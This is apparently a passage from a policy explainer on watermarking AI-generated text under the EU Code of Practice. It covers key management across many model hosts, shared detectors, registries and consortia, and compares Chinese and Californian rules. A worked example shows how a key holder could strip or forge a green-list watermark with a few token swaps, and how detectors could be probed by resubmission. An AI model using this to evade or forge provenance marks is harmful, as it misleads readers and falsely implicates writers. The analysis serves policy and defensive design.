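Stricter settings prevent most false matches but require moderately longer texts. With a hundred keys, a text has to be about two and a half times as long as with one, but going from a hundred keys to a thousand adds only about 50 tokens. Articles of several hundred words should be long enough.

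The practical difficulties are worse. An editor would first have to find all the hosts, including small ones and those that have closed, then send each an article that may be confidential. Some hosts would restrict their detectors to approved experts, and each would have its own application process. The Commission anticipated some of these problems in the Code. Signatories must delete submitted text after checking it, and detection is generally free. A signatory that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities. But hosts that have not signed the Code have made none of these promises.

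### What a shared or public key would risk

If all the hosts used the same key, one detector would cover them. But a hundred companies would have to keep it secret, and a single leak would compromise the watermark on all their text. If they published the key, anyone could run the detector without permission, but could also use the key to remove or forge the watermark.

In this example, a marked text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. The detector flags any text of that length with at least 117 green tokens, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%. Someone with the key can see which tokens are green and needs to replace at most about 14 of them with red ones to escape detection. Without the key, they would have to replace tokens blindly. Each replacement randomly resets the colour of the new token and the one after it, which removes 0.3 green tokens on average, so escaping would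 take about 47 replacements, or nearly a quarter of the text.

Anyone with the key can forge the watermark just as easily. A human-written text of the same length has about 100 green tokens, so changing 17 red words to green ones would trigger the detector. A student could do this to a classmate's essay, or a political campaign to an opponent's article. Because the watermark is so easy to forge, it is poor evidence against a writer who denies using a model.

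The Commission's ideal detector is one that people can run on their own devices, but for watermarks such as the green list and SynthID-Text, the program would have to contain the key, and a skilled user could extract it. Keeping the detector on the company's servers hides the key, but someone with unlimited access can still edit a text and resubmit it until the detector no longer flags it. The Code therefore encourages companies to limit how many requests a user can make.

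### Shared detectors and registries

The Commission gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Signatories can choose among several methods, and with any of them, the editor would not need to contact a hundred hosts.

With a standard way of sending queries, a website could pass an article to every registered detector and combine the answers. It would need public registries of detectors, and the Code encourages signatories to enter theirs. The hosts could keep separate keys, so a leak at one would not affect the others. However, the website would have to correct for the number of detectors to avoid the false matches shown in the table. It would also have to trust each host's reported false positive rate.

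Another method is a public signpost, a second mark that anyone can read to find out which detector to use. For a hundred hosts it needs only seven bits, which allow 128 combinations. But plain text has little room for a second mark, particularly near the 200-token limit. People could also remove or forge the signpost because it is public. A forged one would do limited harm, since it would only direct the editor to a detector that finds no watermark. If the signpost were removed, the editor would have to try every detector.

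Companies can also form a consortium to run a shared detector, but they must let other signatories join. The consortium could give each host of a model a different key and keep a copy of each. It could then search for every key at once, without any host seeing another's. This seems the best fit for open-weight models with many small hosts, although it would concentrate the keys in one place, and someone would have to pay for the computing.

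Free marking tools can bring more hosts into such an arrangement. Mistral published one in summer 2026, which it designed with the makers of the software that many hosts use to run models. Google had already released the code for SynthID-Text, and OpenAI plans to publish its technology too. A small host no longer needs its own researchers to comply. But the tools don't come with a common key, so each host that adopts one on its own adds another key that detectors have to check.

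A watermark in the weights would avoid the many-keys problem, since every host's text would carry the developer's mark and one detector could check it all. It would also mark text from people running the model at home, at least until they fine-tuned it. Europe gave up these advantages when it made the marks in the first draft optional. A host that quantised or fine-tuned the model would still have to test whether the mark had survived, and add its own if it had not.

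All the other solutions depend on hosts that want to comply. Someone who runs Qwen privately has no reason to join a consortium or register a key, so the editor's combined search would find nothing for an article generated this way, just as it would for one written by a person.

### Chinese and Californian rules

China and California also have laws on marking AI-generated content, but they differ from the European one in what they cover and whom they bind.

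| Law | Covers text? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | Providers of AI systems |
| China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025 | Yes | AI services open to the public, online platforms, app stores and users who post AI content |
| California's SB 942 | No, only images, video and audio | Providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users |
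| California's AB 853 | No | Large platforms, sites that offer AI systems for download, and makers of cameras and recorders |

China relies more on visible labels. A service has to add a notice to machine-written text where people could otherwise mistake its origin, and put a hidden label in the metadata of files. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms have to look for the hidden labels and warn readers, and users have to declare AI-generated content when they post it. The users' duty applies whether or not a service marked the text, so it also covers text from private copies of open-weight models. But a platform that receives unlabeled plain text has to rely on the user's honesty or on a detector that works without marks.

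California's legislature came closer to regulating the open weights themselves. From 2027, AB 853, passed in 2025, forbids websites from knowingly offering downloads of generative AI systems that do not add the hidden disclosures required by SB 942. The law covers sites that offer model weights, so it could affect Hugging Face. But the disclosures apply only to images, video and audio, so a site can still offer language models that leave all their text unmarked.
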